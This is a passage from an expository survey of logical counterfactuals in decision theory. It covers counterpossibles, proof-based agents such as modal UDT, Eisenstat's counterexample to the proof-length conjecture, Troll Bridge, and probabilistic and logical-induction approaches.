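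For an agent that needs to choose, this is no better than material implication, since it implies that every action the agent doesn't take would have led to every payoff. Causal decision theory avoids the problem by supposing a different physical event, such as a hand reaching for the other box, which could have happened. FDT supposes that a mathematical function has a different value, which isn't true in any possible world.

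Timothy Williamson is the best-known recent defender of the standard view. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes and replies to his defense. Williamson argues that the view gives a simple and powerful logic, and compares its critics to the logicians who for centuries refused to accept that "every F is G" is true when there are no Fs. Some counterpossibles do seem false, but Williamson explains this as a side effect of rules of thumb that work for ordinary counterfactuals and mislead us here. Even if he is right, an agent can't rank its actions by which counterpossibles are true, since on this view they all are. It would have to use the rules of thumb, and nobody has written them down in a form that a program could apply to its own output.

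The main alternative is to add impossible worlds, where impossible things are true. Daniel Nolan defended this approach in an influential 1997 paper. A counterpossible can then be false, because B may be false in the most similar impossible world where A is true. This fits most people's judgments better, but whether a counterpossible is true then depends on which impossible worlds count as similar, and Jenny notes that earlier accounts had trouble with this question.

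Newcomb's problem shows why an agent needs to know which impossible worlds are most similar to ours. Suppose the agent in fact takes one box, and consider two impossible worlds in which it takes both. In the first, its program returned "one box" when the predictor ran it but returns "both" when the agent acts. This world differs very little from ours, but the same program has given two answers to the same question, and the agent gets $1,001,000. In the second, the program returns "both" each time, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent should take both boxes if the first world is more similar to ours, and one box if the second is. A theory of impossible worlds therefore helps only after someone has settled the question that divides causal decision theory from FDT.

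Jenny's own argument against the standard view comes from mathematics. No algorithm can decide which programs halt (the halting problem), which formulas of logic are valid (the validity problem), or which statements of arithmetic are true. Jenny argues that these limits are necessary. Yet specialists accept that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but deny that arithmetical truth would be. Textbooks use such conditionals to explain what it means for one problem to be reducible to another. If all counterpossibles were true, every undecidable problem would be reducible to every other, and the theory of relative computability would have no subject matter. Jenny concludes that philosophers should change their account of conditionals rather than dismiss an established science.

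One reply is that the textbook conditionals are shorthand for claims about oracles. A machine with an oracle for the validity problem can solve the halting problem but can't decide arithmetical truth, and such an oracle is fanciful but not strictly impossible. Jenny agrees that this picks out the right relation, but argues that the conditionals come first. In his standard textbook, for instance, Hartley Rogers tests several technical definitions of reducibility against an intuitive notion he has explained with a conditional.

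Jenny adapts another of Williamson's arguments to this case. If the validity problem is necessarily undecidable, then "the validity problem is decidable" and "the validity problem is both decidable and undecidable" are equivalent, since neither is true in any possible world. If one may swap such equivalents in a counterfactual, then the conditional about arithmetical truth is equivalent to one that starts from an explicit contradiction, and it is much less clear that this second conditional is false. Jenny replies that the swap relies on a principle by which every impossible supposition implies everything, so the argument assumes what it is meant to show.

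Jenny also gives an exact theory of similarity for these conditionals, so no one has to judge by intuition which worlds are similar. Each "world" is a collection of problems that count as decidable there, together with everything one could compute from them. The actual world contains only the problems that really are decidable. To evaluate "if the validity problem were decidable", one moves to the smallest collection that includes the validity problem. This collection includes the halting problem, because a solution to the validity problem yields one to the halting problem, but it doesn't include arithmetical truth, which is far harder. So it is true that the halting problem would then be decidable, and false that arithmetical truth would be.

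This is the kind of theory FDT lacks, but it doesn't apply to an agent's choice. Jenny's worlds differ only in which problems are decidable. A halting program's output is already decidable, so the program doesn't return a different output in any of these worlds.

The chain of levels in provability logic comes closer. Its low levels, where an agent may take actions it doesn't really take, serve as exactly defined impossible worlds, and Fallenstein's third-person counterfactuals are based on what happens there. But Jenny could test the model of computability against conditionals that mathematicians had agreed on for decades. Nobody has comparably settled judgments about what would follow if a program returned something else, so the definition can only be tested on simple problems where the right answer seems obvious.

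## 2015 to 2019: Cases where the repaired agent still reasons wrongly

Between 2015 and 2019, several simple problems counted against proof-based decision theory. In each, most people roughly agree on what would follow from an action, but PA proves something else. One concerns a program other than the agent, a case the chicken rule was never meant to cover. In the rest, the rule works as intended, since PA has no proof that the agent won't take the action it rejects. But PA still proves something strange about that action.

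### The best action for a program that always returns Low

The proof-based agent searches for its own best action, but one can use the same search to advise somebody else. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares wrote it as a function that takes a description of any world E and any agent A inside it, and reports the best action open to that agent:

```
GlobalUDT(E, A):
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
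        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves A() = a → E() = u, return a
    return a default action
```

Modal UDT is the special case in which a program asks this question about itself.

Soares tried the function on the program that always returns Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program returns neither High nor Med, so it also proves that either would yield 3, and the function returns whichever of the two it checks first. Soares and Fallenstein note that this can happen whenever PA proves that the agent won't take some action.

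Modal UDT is safe when it searches for proofs about itself in PA, but a version of the function that searches in ZFC would recommend the wrong action to the same agent. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, modal UDT cooperates and gets 2. ZFC can prove that PA is sound and that the agent cooperates. It therefore proves that defecting would bring 3, so the function recommends defecting. But if the agent had defected, its copy would have defected too, and both would have got 1. The agent's safety therefore depends on using a proof system too weak to predict its action.

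Fallenstein's test for third-person counterfactuals gives no outcome for Med or High, and it is debatable whether a better theory should give one. In provability logic the program reduces to the constant "Low" and the world to the constant "payoff 1", and neither formula shows whether the world got its answer by running the agent. *Third-person counterfactuals* concludes that the question, posed in this way, has no good answer, though a richer description of the world might supply one. Soares wanted a theory that returns High but wasn't convinced that one is possible or even meaningful. A reply under the post supports this doubt with a case in which the world uses the same one-line program in two places. Supposing that the program returns High could then mean changing one copy, the other, or both, and each reading gives a different result.

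One could therefore dismiss the example by arguing that a program that never deliberates has no alternatives to ask about. That objection doesn't apply to a program that compares its actions.

### An action that pays unless the agent provably avoids it

Fallenstein's example from 2015 is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem:

```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if A() = 1:
        return 0 if PA proves A() ≠ 1, otherwise 10
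```

The penalty in the last line never applies. If an agent takes action 1, then "A() ≠ 1" is false, and PA cannot prove it because PA is sound. So every program that takes action 1 gets 10, including one that takes it unconditionally, while modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5.

The chain of levels shows what goes wrong. The agent looks for proofs of a payoff of 10, then 5, then 0, and considers action 1 before action 2:

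| Level | Does "A() ≠ 1" count as provable? | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above | no | 2 | 5 |

At level 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent acts on its first question and takes action 1, but the penalty applies and it gets 0. From level 1 on, that result refutes the claim that action 1 yields 10. Action 1 occurs only at level 0, so the implication A() = 1 → U() = 0 is true at every level, and PA proves it. If the agent considers action 2 first, action 1 occurs only at level 1, where the penalty also applies, and the agent again gets 5.

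These levels have a meaning in ordinary logic. A *model* of PA is any collection of objects in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model. Non-standard models also contain extra numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in all models of PA. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, "PA proves a contradiction" is true in some models. In those models, the number that codes the supposed proof is one of the extra numbers, so no one could write the proof down, but the axioms of PA don't rule it out.

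PA therefore proves A() = a → U() = u exactly when U() returns u in every model in which A() returns a. The agent's real action is the one it takes in the standard model, so it takes the alternatives only in non-standard models. The chicken rule guarantees that each action occurs in at least one model, because some non-standard model contains a "proof" that the agent won't take the action, and the agent takes it in response. Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but its search from best to worst has the same effect. In this world, every model where the agent takes action 1 also contains a "proof" that it doesn't, so the penalty applies in all of them.

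Fallenstein derived the result with Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1".

1. Suppose that PA proves X. By the text of U(), PA then proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 yields 5, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have taken action 1 only because PA proves that it yields 10, or that it yields 5.
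3. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves A() ≠ 1.
4. So if PA proves X, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, which gives PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ X.
5. With the text of U(), this gives PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

Because PA is sound, the agent can't take action 1, since by X there would then be a proof that it doesn't.

The implication in step 5 is true only because the agent doesn't take action 1, so the proof is spurious in the usual sense. But the spurious proofs in the original 5-and-10 problem started from a proof that the agent wouldn't take the $10. Here PA has no proof of A() ≠ 1, so the chicken rule isn't triggered.

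A stronger proof system helps at first. If the agent may also use the axiom that PA is consistent, it ignores level 0, takes action 1 and gets 10. But if the world program also checks for proofs in the stronger system, the agent goes back to taking action 2. The evil problems likewise defeat each agent at its own strength. Fallenstein thought the new example was more troubling because the standard for judging the agent fails too. On an evil problem, third-person counterfactuals sensibly imply that the agent made no mistake. In the new example, every action leads to some outcome by Fallenstein's definition, so the case counts as fully informative. But under that definition action 1 leads to 0 and the agent chose well, so the method for detecting mistakes contains the same mistake as the agent's reasoning.

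### The conjecture that short proofs mark genuine consequences

Comparing proof lengths is another possible way to tell serious implications from silly ones. For the exhaustive agent of 2010 in Newcomb's problem, the proof that taking both boxes yields 1,000 only follows the text of the world program, while a proof that it yields 5,000,000 would first have to simulate the agent's whole search. At a MIRI workshop in May 2015, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed that, for any two statements φ and ψ, ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ.

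Garrabrant left the conjecture informal on purpose. It didn't define "legitimate counterfactual consequence" and relied on examples to convey the meaning. One example is that if I take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the second box is empty, whether or not I am the kind of person who takes both. "Much shorter" could mean half as long. Garrabrant also didn't specify a proof system, so that nobody could refute the conjecture merely by exploiting one system's quirks. The conjecture gave only a sufficient condition. Most participants expected the conjecture to be false, and they began to call it "the Trolljecture" after repeatedly failing to find a counterexample.

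Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample soon afterwards and set out a simplified version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    otherwise, return 5

A():
    if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

The agent is a simplified version of modal UDT. Action 2 always yields 5, so the agent only needs to know whether action 1 provably yields 10. PA is consistent, so taking action 1 would yield 10, but PA proves that action 1 yields 0.

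The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let T be PA with one extra axiom, "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0". The following steps take place inside T:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise U() would have returned 0.
2. The agent returned 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and can read the agent's code, so PA also proves A() = 1. Combined with step 2, PA proves U() = 10.
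4. So PA already proves "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0". Adding a theorem as an axiom adds nothing, so if PA is consistent, T is too. By step 1, T is consistent.

T has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, so PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

PA has no proof of the opposite, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, because in a model of PA where PA is inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, and U() returns 0. Only A() = 1 → U() = 0 has a proof, so the conjecture's condition is met however one reads "much shorter". The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0. By the same argument, it also implies that PA would have been inconsistent.

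To answer the possible objection that a missing proof isn't the same as a long one, Eisenstat limited the agent's search to proofs of length n. PA can still prove that action 1 yields 0, and the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, but only from the fact that the agent doesn't take action 1, which is shown by running the agent to the end and seeing that it returns 2. That proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The short proof therefore gives the wrong answer and the long one gives the sensible answer, which reverses the pattern that inspired the conjecture.

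Eisenstat argued from how the proof works that we shouldn't dismiss the intuition and accept that action 1 would have yielded 0. Step 2 infers from the action that the search must have succeeded. This is valid but "causally backwards", since the search determines the action. Pearl's method evaluates an intervention by first cutting the arrows that lead into the action, so that supposing a different action changes nothing upstream. The proof instead reasons upstream from the action to the search, from the search to the consistency of PA, and from there to the payoff. Eisenstat concluded that logic doesn't yet have a good analogue of cutting the arrows.

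Eisenstat had also considered a milder interpretation, in which what counts as a counterfactual consequence might depend on what one knows. We know that PA is consistent, but someone who reasons only within PA doesn't. That ignorance should leave the result of action 1 open, however. It would be reasonable for PA to have no proof either way, or for an agent to divide its confidence between 0 and 10, but this agent has a proof that the result is 0.

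Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem is also a counterexample, because PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 10. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revised the idea to use a different measure, a "distance" based on the length of proofs from a set of axioms, but Eisenstat refuted that version too.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's result was hard to follow in its abstract form, and it became widely known through a story. Abram Demski told it in *Troll Bridge* (2019), crediting the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge and could instead take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the formal version, the troll checks only whether PA is inconsistent:

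```
U():
    if A() = cross, return −10 if PA is inconsistent, otherwise 10
    if A() = stay, return 0
```

The agent looks for the action with the best provable result. Suppose it is modal UDT and goes through the payoffs 10, 0 and −10 in that order, considering crossing before staying for each one. Let X be the statement A() = cross → U() = −10.

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
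2. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have crossed only because PA proves that crossing yields 10, or that it yields 0.
3. Either result conflicts with X, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA then proves, from the false antecedent, that crossing yields 10. PA can verify that it has this proof, and it can see from the code that the agent crosses if there is one. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
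5. By steps 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can formalize all of this, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ X.

The agent has now proved that crossing yields −10 and that staying yields 0, so it stays. Because PA is consistent, the bridge would have held, and a program that always crosses gets 10.

Two details of this proof came from the discussion under Demski's post. The post explains step 4 only briefly, so readers had to reconstruct it. It also applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which one commenter pointed out is not valid in general. From A → (□B → B) one can't always infer A → B. If A is □B → B, the first formula is trivially true, but the inference would give (□B → B) → B, which PA doesn't prove for every B. The proof above avoids this problem by applying the theorem to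 the whole implication X.

The same commenter objected that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code. This is true of modal UDT. Suppose the agent checks whether staying yields 10 before it checks crossing. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that staying yields 10, and the agent would stay. PA can prove this, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and crossing yields 10. The agent therefore crosses and gets 10. It does the right thing, but its reasoning is no better than before, because it now treats its own crossing as a guarantee that PA is consistent.

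Demski answered, first, that it is worrying if whether an agent reasons well depends on a detail such as its default action, because nobody has a rule for setting such details correctly in advance. Second, one can adapt the troll to the agent. For the agent that considers staying first, the troll need only blow up the bridge whenever PA proves its own inconsistency, which also never happens. That agent then has a proof that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

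Demski doesn't blame the proof-based agent for staying, since it acts only on proofs and its safety on the bridge depends on the consistency of its own logic, which it can't prove. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded looks "crazy". Demski compares this to the smoking lesion problem, in which evidential decision theory is often said to advise against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In both cases, a hidden defect would make the agent more likely to act in a certain way and would also cause the harm, so the agent avoids the act because it would be a sign of the defect. Both agents treat an action like an observation, adding it to what they already accept and seeing what follows. Slepnev's agent was meant to choose the output of an algorithm, but on this point it behaves like an evidential agent.

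### Imagining another action means imagining that arithmetic is broken

A deterministic agent takes only one action in the standard model, so a proof search can consider alternatives only in nonstandard models. The program that always returns Low does so in every model, so any claim about what happens if it returns Med is provable. An agent whose action depends on a proof search acts differently in some nonstandard models, but only those where the search finds a proof that doesn't actually exist. In Eisenstat's world and in the original Troll Bridge, the rejected action occurs only in models where PA proves a contradiction, so the agent can't consider taking it without considering a situation in which its own logic has failed.

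In many problems this is harmless. When modal UDT plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, it defects only at level 1, but the payoff there is still correct, because the payoff table doesn't involve provability and both players still make the same move. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, taking the $10 yields 10 whether or not PA is consistent. The broken models give correct answers as long as what is broken in them doesn't affect the payoff. Fallenstein, Eisenstat and Demski each describe a world in which it does affect the payoff.

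Benson-Tilsen had shown that agents with a provability oracle need the chicken rule, or something equivalent, to be safe from spurious proofs. The rule ensures that every action occurs in some model, but the models it supplies are the ones that cause trouble here. Demski calls this a "catch-22". Dropping the rule would bring back the older spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Keeping it means that the agent will sometimes evaluate an action by imagining that its own reasoning is unsound.

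### Whether the agent's reasoning is sane after all

Several of Demski's readers thought the agent on the bridge was reasoning well. One paraphrased the agent's argument roughly like this: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent; only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and I should not cross.

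Demski answered with an example from chess. A player could force checkmate in four moves by first moving the queen into danger. But the player reasons that only poor players expose their queen, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move would therefore lead to a loss. The player should instead work out what follows from the move before deciding whether it is foolish. A player who assumes from the start that it is foolish may avoid a good move only because avoiding it has made it look foolish.

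The reader replied that such caution can be sensible. Someone whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made some weak moves, should distrust a line that would especially attract a weak player and turn out badly for one. Demski agreed, and conceded that the reasoning about the bridge makes sense if it really is like this. But Demski still held that it is unreasonable to expect mistakes after a move because the move is foolish if the only reason for calling it foolish is that one expects mistakes after it. It is hard to say whether the proof about the bridge is circular in this way. One could argue that the agent has an independent reason to think crossing is foolish, since it can't know that crossing is safe and never takes risks. Demski could imagine accepting that defense for the proof-based agent, and based the argument mainly on agents that use probabilities, which ought to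 be able to take a calculated risk.

The defense supports the agent's choice better than its belief. An agent that acts only on guarantees has a good reason to stay, because staying guarantees 0 and it can't find a comparable guarantee for crossing. This reason requires only that there is no proof that the bridge is safe. But PA also proves that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, and the agent's caution doesn't justify that conclusion.

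Another commenter suggested that a bystander who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. On this view, the agent's conditional is correct for someone who learns of the action from outside, but wrong for the agent while it decides, when it should consider only what its action would bring about. Demski agreed.

A bolder defense accepts that the agent controls the consistency of PA. If the agent's source code implies that it won't take an action and it takes that action anyway, PA is inconsistent, just as it would be if a ball both stopped and kept rolling. On this view, people reject the idea only because they don't take seriously that their logic might fail. Demski replied that the ball is a bad comparison, because PA proves that no statement is both true and false, and so can rule out such a ball without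 proving its own consistency. But Demski didn't find it absurd in principle for an action to control whether PA is consistent. The remaining objections were that the agent seems certain of the explosion only because it is certain of it, and that agents who think like this do badly.

The bold defense should be taken seriously, since updateless decision theory already requires accepting that an agent can control mathematical facts. When the agent cooperates with its copy, it treats what another program returns as depending on its choice. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason not to extend it to the consistency of PA. Eisenstat's remark about backwards reasoning gives the best available reason. The copy's output depends on the same computation as the agent's, whereas the consistency of PA helps to determine what the agent's search finds, and so lies upstream of the choice. But "upstream" has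 no definition for mathematical facts, so an agent could not yet apply this diagnosis as a rule.

### Whether the problems are unfair

The other common reply is that these worlds are unfair because what happens in them depends on how the agent reasons, as seems to be the case with a troll that objects to certain kinds of reasoning.

Fallenstein's definition of an extensional problem gives a way to check whether these problems are fair. The world that contains the constant program only runs it and looks up the payoff, so it is clearly fair. Eisenstat's is also fair, because it runs the agent and then checks whether PA is consistent, which doesn't depend on the agent. Its table assigns 10 to action 1 and 5 to action 2. The troll in the story examines the agent's reasons, but the formula ignores them and gives 10 to every agent that crosses and 0 to every agent that stays. PA can prove that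 any two agents that take the same action in this problem get the same payoff.

Only Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem fails the test, because its payoff is defined in terms of what PA proves about the agent. But every program that takes action 1 gets 10, whether or not PA can prove that it does. What PA proves never changes the payoff a program actually receives, so the complaint is weak even here.

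One of Demski's readers raised a subtler form of the objection, arguing that a troll can trap almost any agent if we can freely choose what counts as a bad reason. Suppose the troll punishes anyone who crosses despite a proof that crossing ends badly. A Löbian argument then threatens a wide range of agents, including some that don't base their counterfactuals on proofs. Demski answered that this troll assumes what is in dispute, since it punishes agents for not being guided by such proofs. A troll is a fair test of a theory only if the theory's own supporters would agree that the reason is bad. For a proof-based agent, a contradiction in PA meets that standard. But Demski had met supporters of the theory who called the problem unfair because they thought the agent could reasonably believe that it controls the consistency of PA, so their complaint depends on whether that belief is reasonable.

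Fallenstein's optimality theorem provides a better defense. Because Eisenstat's world and Troll Bridge are extensional, modal UDT succeeds in both when given a strong enough consistency axiom. With the axiom that PA is consistent, it crosses the bridge and gets 10. A troll that checks the stronger system will stop this agent too, but with a still stronger axiom the agent crosses again. One could say, as with the evil problems, that the agent chooses correctly and only lacks a piece of information.

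A lack of information doesn't fully explain the agent's reasoning about the bridge, since it should have left the agent without an answer. That happens in a world Fallenstein used for comparison, which rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. When modal UDT considers action 1 first, it takes that action at levels 0 and 2, with a bad result at level 0 and a good one at level 2. PA therefore can't prove what action 1 leads to, and the test for third-person counterfactuals gives no outcome for it, which fairly reflects what PA leaves open. On the bridge, the agent knows just as little about whether PA is consistent, yet it has a proof that crossing would be a disaster.

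## 2014 to 2026: Attempts to supply a better conditional

An agent that interprets "if I do this" as a material implication can be certain, without good reason, that an action will lead to disaster. Researchers have proposed several replacements, and two problems are natural tests for them. In the 5-and-10 problem, a good conditional should give 10 as the payoff for taking the $10, even if the agent expects to take the $5. In Troll Bridge, the value of crossing should depend on the probability the agent assigns to its logic being inconsistent.

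The obvious replacement is conditional probability, which also suits worlds with chance events, where PA can't prove an exact payoff. Soares and Fallenstein considered this change in 2014. The agent would compare its actions by

E(U | A() = a) = Σ u · P(U() = u and A() = a) / P(A() = a), summed over all utilities u.

If the agent has worked out that it won't take action a, both probabilities are zero and the formula is undefined. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can therefore assign any value to the $10 without contradicting its other beliefs. If that value is below 5, the agent takes the $5, and its certainty turns out to be correct.

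The same problem still puzzles philosophers. In *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) considers the reply that real agents always have some chance of making a mistake, so no action has probability zero. But someone who picks a donut over a year of torture seems to have no chance of picking the torture. The reply also causes a problem for Good's theorem, which is usually taken to mean that, under certain conditions, a perfectly rational agent can expect to choose at least as well with more information as with less. This isn't true of imperfect agents, so the theorem requires an agent that is certain to maximize, and for that agent every inferior option has probability zero. Pruss thinks one could probably treat the perfect agent as a limit of increasingly good imperfect agents, but would prefer to avoid this.

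A probabilistic chicken rule avoids the zeros by making the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero. The rule guarantees only that each action's probability is positive. That probability may come entirely from far-fetched situations, such as a cosmic ray hitting the agent's hardware, in which case the agent's estimate for the action describes those situations. *Troll Bridge* connects this rule, which ensures that an agent can reason about every action, to random exploration. An exploring agent occasionally tries each action, whatever it expects, so it has some experience of them all.

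### Logical induction and its two obstacles

To use conditional probabilities, the agent must be uncertain about a fact it could in principle compute. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every provable statement probability 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and improves them over time. The statements can concern unsolved problems, the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

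The algorithm, called a logical inductor, works like a market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a contract is the probability the algorithm assigns to the statement. Each day, the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers an agent that uses these prices to make decisions. The agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and takes whichever amount has the higher conditional expectation. There is a logical inductor with which it settles on the $5 instead of learning to take the $10.

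In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if the agent takes the $5, and 0 if the agent takes the $10. The other traders can't move the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The bet about the $5 was accurate, and the market refunds the bet about the $10 because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Like Slepnev's truthful but misleading module, it is never penalized for what it predicts about an action the agent doesn't take.

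Slepnev pointed out in the comments that modal UDT already solves this problem, so the fault seemed to lie in the approximation. Eisenstat agreed that the example could be repaired if the inductor were propositionally consistent and assigned probability 1 to everything it has proved. But the inductor was meant to handle problems in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalize from experience. Another reader suggested funding traders who bet that each action has at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't bankrupt the misleading trader, which loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

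Exploration does make the trader lose money. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold ε, and it learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days. However, an agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous. For example, a door might hide a monster able to destroy the universe, with no way to check except by opening it. But an agent that refuses to open such doors may never learn that they are harmless.

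Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it only to explore. Garrabrant gives an example in which the payoff, up to a constant factor, is

A + 100 · P(A = 5).

Here A is the agent's choice of 5 or 10, and P is the probability from the agent's own inductor. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent gains a little from its choice and much more from a favorable prediction. An agent that always takes 5 gets 105, and one that always takes 10 gets 10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the prediction is the same whichever action the agent tries. Taking 10 always appears to bring 5 more, so the agent learns to take 10 and gets about 10.

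The other obstacle concerns facts that the agent learns before it acts. Suppose a bit b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent knows its value but a powerful predictor doesn't. If b is 1, the agent gets up to 100 extra, depending on the probability the predictor assigned to the agent taking 5 if b were 0. The best policy is to take 10 when b is 1 and 5 when b is 0, which averages 57.5. But when b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0, and when b is 0, it has no extra reward to gain. It therefore takes 10 in both cases and averages 10.

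Garrabrant considers this important because similar situations are common. A person without a secret may benefit from being evasive anyway, so that evasiveness reveals nothing when they do have one. Updateless decision theory would choose the policy using the agent's prior from before it learned b, but a logical inductor has no such prior to return to.

Even good probabilities may not be enough to settle a counterfactual. *Counterfactuals thick and thin* considers an action A and another fact C, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are in fact 0. To work out what C would have been if A had been 1, one can hold C fixed, which gives 0, or hold fixed whether A and C are equal, which gives 1. The probabilities fit both answers equally well. For physical events, a causal model can show that C should be held fixed, but logical induction supplies only the probabilities.

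### A limit in place of exploration

Jessica Taylor, who had also worked on logical induction, solved the 5-and-10 problem without exploration. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* starts from the observation that the bad outcome is unstable. An agent that is certain to take the $5 can believe anything about what would happen if it took the $10, but if it assigns any positive probability to taking the $10, its estimate is exactly right.

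Taylor therefore defines the missing conditional probabilities as limits. The agent consults an imaginary device, a conditional oracle, that compares conditional probabilities of programs' outputs with given numbers. The programs may also consult the oracle, so its answers must be accurate about a world that depends on them. If a condition has probability zero, the answer must be a limit of accurate answers from nearby cases in which everything possible has positive probability. Taylor proved that such an oracle exists. In all the nearby cases the $10 is the better choice, so the agent takes it. Game theorists use a similar idea, trembling-hand equilibrium, to test a strategy against players who make very rare mistakes.

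Taylor later found a serious problem with how the method handles three actions. It splits the choice between two agents. The first can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In one stable outcome, the first agent always passes control and the second always chooses 1/2, because it believes that if it chose 1, the first would take 0. The first agent never takes 0, but in the nearby cases that define the limit, it may be more likely to take 0 when the second chooses 1. The second agent's choice can therefore depend on a threat that has probability zero and would be irrational to carry out.

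Infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, can express similar limits. *Two Notions of Best Response* defines an action as a best response if, after some infinitesimal change to the probabilities, every action has a defined expected utility and no other action has a higher one. This is like exploring on a share of occasions that shrinks to zero. But the definition requires only that such a change exists, and the right infinitesimal probabilities for false statements of logic are far from obvious.

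Taylor's agent doesn't act on proofs, so the Troll Bridge argument doesn't apply to it directly. But like modal UDT, it relies on alternatives in which something has gone slightly wrong. In modal UDT's alternatives, PA is inconsistent, and in the alternatives Taylor's agent considers, the oracle is slightly inaccurate about itself. A payoff that depended on the oracle's accuracy might mislead the agent much as Troll Bridge misleads a proof-based one.

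### Troll Bridge with probabilities

Conditional probability does not protect agents that do accept proofs. In the probabilistic version of *Troll Bridge*, the agent assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. It crosses if P(cross) = 0 and stays if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. As before, crossing safely is worth 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10. Let X be the statement that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.

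1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X. Unless P(cross) = 0, it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it would stay.
3. It must therefore have crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if PA proves X, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would bring −10, and it stays. Unlike an agent that needs a proof of safety, this one should be able to take a calculated risk. If it assigns probability p to an explosion, crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is more than 0 whenever p is below one half. But the proof sets p to 1, so the agent would stay even if an explosion brought only −0.000001.

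Changing the details of the agent doesn't help. If it crosses when there is a tie, the troll can punish crossing on a tie as well. The problem also doesn't require the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem. It could let an agent see that the bridge holds, but the troll for this agent also counts a random crossing as crossing "for a dumb reason" and punishes it, so the proof goes through as before. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then find the proof one day and stop. One reader doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money favored crossing. The answer was that the proof would bankrupt that trader if prices jump to certainty as soon as the inductor proves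 something. It was less clear what happens if prices only approach certainty quickly.

An ordinary learning program that doesn't reason about logic can also fail to cross, because every experiment ends in an explosion. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses on its first attempt for a good reason and keeps crossing. Demski considers this a much milder problem, since the outcome depends on the program's initial beliefs, whereas the agent that accepts proofs refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

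### Erasing what the agent knows about itself

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) tries to avoid impossible suppositions. Leong looks for complete, consistent descriptions of the world, called raw counterfactuals, in which the agent was different all along. A causal decision theorist would instead imagine a defector cooperating without changing the agent's past, so that someone disposed to defect "magically" cooperates. If only one action fits what we know, Leong erases some information about the agent until several do.

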